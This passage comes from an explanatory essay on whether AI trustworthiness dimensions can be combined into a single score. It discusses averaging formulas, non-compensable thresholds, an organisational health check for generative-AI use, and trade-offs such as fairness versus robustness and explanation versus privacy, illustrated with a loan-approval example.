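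These intervals cover uncertainty in the test results, but not in the choice of formula. Sokolov and colleagues mention three kinds of average that a tester could use. The ordinary average of the four scores is 0.70 for both system A and system B. The geometric average gives A only 0.52, because low scores pull it down sharply, and the quadratic average gives A 0.78, because high scores count for more. B gets 0.70 on all three. The intervals also can't show whether the measure of explainability is a good one. A lender could know precisely how much predictions change without certain features and still not know whether any applicant understands the explanations.

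### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, reject totals altogether. They define trustworthiness as a property of the relation between a user and a system, and not of the system alone. For them, a system is trustworthy if the user has adequate grounds to rely on its output, check it, challenge it or reject it. They set three conditions:

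- **Humility:** the system makes its limits clear.
- **Access:** users can inspect and challenge its outputs.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** it doesn't disregard what some people know, or treat them as less credible, because of who they are.

The conditions are "non-fungible", meaning that doing well on one can't compensate for falling below the required threshold on another. Karnatak and colleagues argue for this by imagining systems that meet two conditions and fail the third. One such system explains its uncertainty clearly and lets users check everything, but relies on sources that leave out certain communities' knowledge. Clearer explanations would not supply the missing knowledge. They conclude that evaluators should check each condition separately and not ask whether a system is trustworthy "overall".

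The argument is convincing for some failures. If system A scores 0.1 for responsibility because it penalises an ethnic group, a refused applicant from that group gains little from A's excellent stability. Averaging the scores implies that other people's gains can cancel out the applicant's loss. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) similarly write in *Trustworthy AI* that a failure in any one aspect can undermine trust in the whole system.

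But the examples show only that each failure is a real defect, not that a system with a defect is never worth relying on or that a small shortfall is as serious as a large one. The thresholds also bring back part of the problem that the conditions were meant to avoid. Karnatak and colleagues let the thresholds depend on context, so someone has to decide, for instance, how much access a loan applicant needs. A strict threshold might exclude every available system, and relaxing it would be a trade-off.

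In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) have a different reason for refusing to calculate a total. Their "health check" is for organisations that use generative AI to develop software. Based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, it describes an organisation on eight dimensions, including how much authority AI agents have, how the organisation checks their work and how closely people oversee them. Each dimension has five levels, but a higher level isn't necessarily better, because the levels need to fit together and suit the organisation's work.

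Adding up an organisation's levels on different dimensions would make no sense, because a higher level is not always better. A bank that let an AI agent change its lending software without adequate checks would be taking a serious risk, and moving up on authority could make it less trustworthy. If a bank already wasted time by requiring three approvals for every spelling correction, moving up on oversight could make it less efficient without making it any safer. Bosch previously helped develop a model with a single scale of five levels, but according to the new paper, such scales hide more than they reveal. The paper's central claim, that trustworthiness depends on the fit between dimensions, still needs testing on more organisations.

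### When improving one dimension harms another

Li and colleagues warn that improving each aspect of trustworthiness separately doesn't guarantee a more trustworthy system, because some improvements get in each other's way. They and Steinle describe several conflicts:

- **Fairness and robustness.** Making a model fairer can make it less accurate or robust for some groups, and making it more robust can make it less fair. For example, a lender might lower the required score for one group from 0.60 to 0.50 to equalise approval rates. If many of that group's scores are close to 0.50, small errors in reported income will now change more of their decisions.
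- **Explanation and privacy.** Attackers can use explanations to infer private information, such as details about people in the training data.
- **Explanation and security.** Explanations can also help attackers copy a model. Someone who submitted thousands of invented loan applications and collected an attribution for each could build a close imitation of the lender's model and look for ways to fool it.
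- **Robustness and accuracy.** Training a model to withstand deliberate attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Some pairs of dimensions don't conflict. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that models robust to small changes in their inputs can do better on new data. How serious a conflict is depends on where people use the model. Steinle points out that explanations are riskier where users have a reason to exploit them, and loan applicants are more likely to have one than doctors.

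A total trust score is easier to misuse when aspects of trustworthiness conflict. The four-part proposal has no dimension for privacy, so a lender could raise its total by publishing more detailed explanations, with no penalty for exposing borrowers' data. A score that left out fairness would reward the opposite mistake of protecting data at the expense of fairness. Knowing what a total leaves out becomes more important as an organisation relies on it more.

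### Why a total can still be useful

Despite these objections, people still have to choose. A bank that needs one loan system has to pick A or B, and a regulator has to either allow a system or forbid it. Someone who refuses to calculate a total still has to decide whether A's clearer explanations outweigh its poor responsibility, and will probably do it by intuition. Steinle criticises papers that compare models one dimension at a time and then declare that a gain on one outweighs a loss on another, without saying how much each should count.

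Publishing the weights opens that judgement to criticism. If the bank chooses A and publishes the scores and weights, anyone can see that the choice depends on giving responsibility less than a quarter of the weight. A consumer group could then object to that weighting. If the bank said only that A was more trustworthy "on balance", the group would find the choice much harder to challenge.

A sensible procedure would combine thresholds with weights. A regulator could first set minimum standards for the dimensions where failure does the most harm to people who have no say in the choice. If it required at least 0.5 for responsibility, A would fail, however good its explanations were. The bank could then use weights to rank the systems that passed, and should publish:

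- the score for each dimension and how uncertain it is
- the thresholds and weights, and who chose them
- which reasonable changes to the weights would change the winner

AgentAudit already does part of this by reporting all ten scores along with the total and letting users change the weights.

The total then depends on how the buyer weights each property, and another buyer could reasonably get a different total from the same test results. A hospital that uses a model only to schedule appointments might care most about stability. A bank and its applicants may disagree about the weights even for the same model, because the bank profits from accurate predictions of repayment, while unfair refusals hurt applicants who would have repaid.
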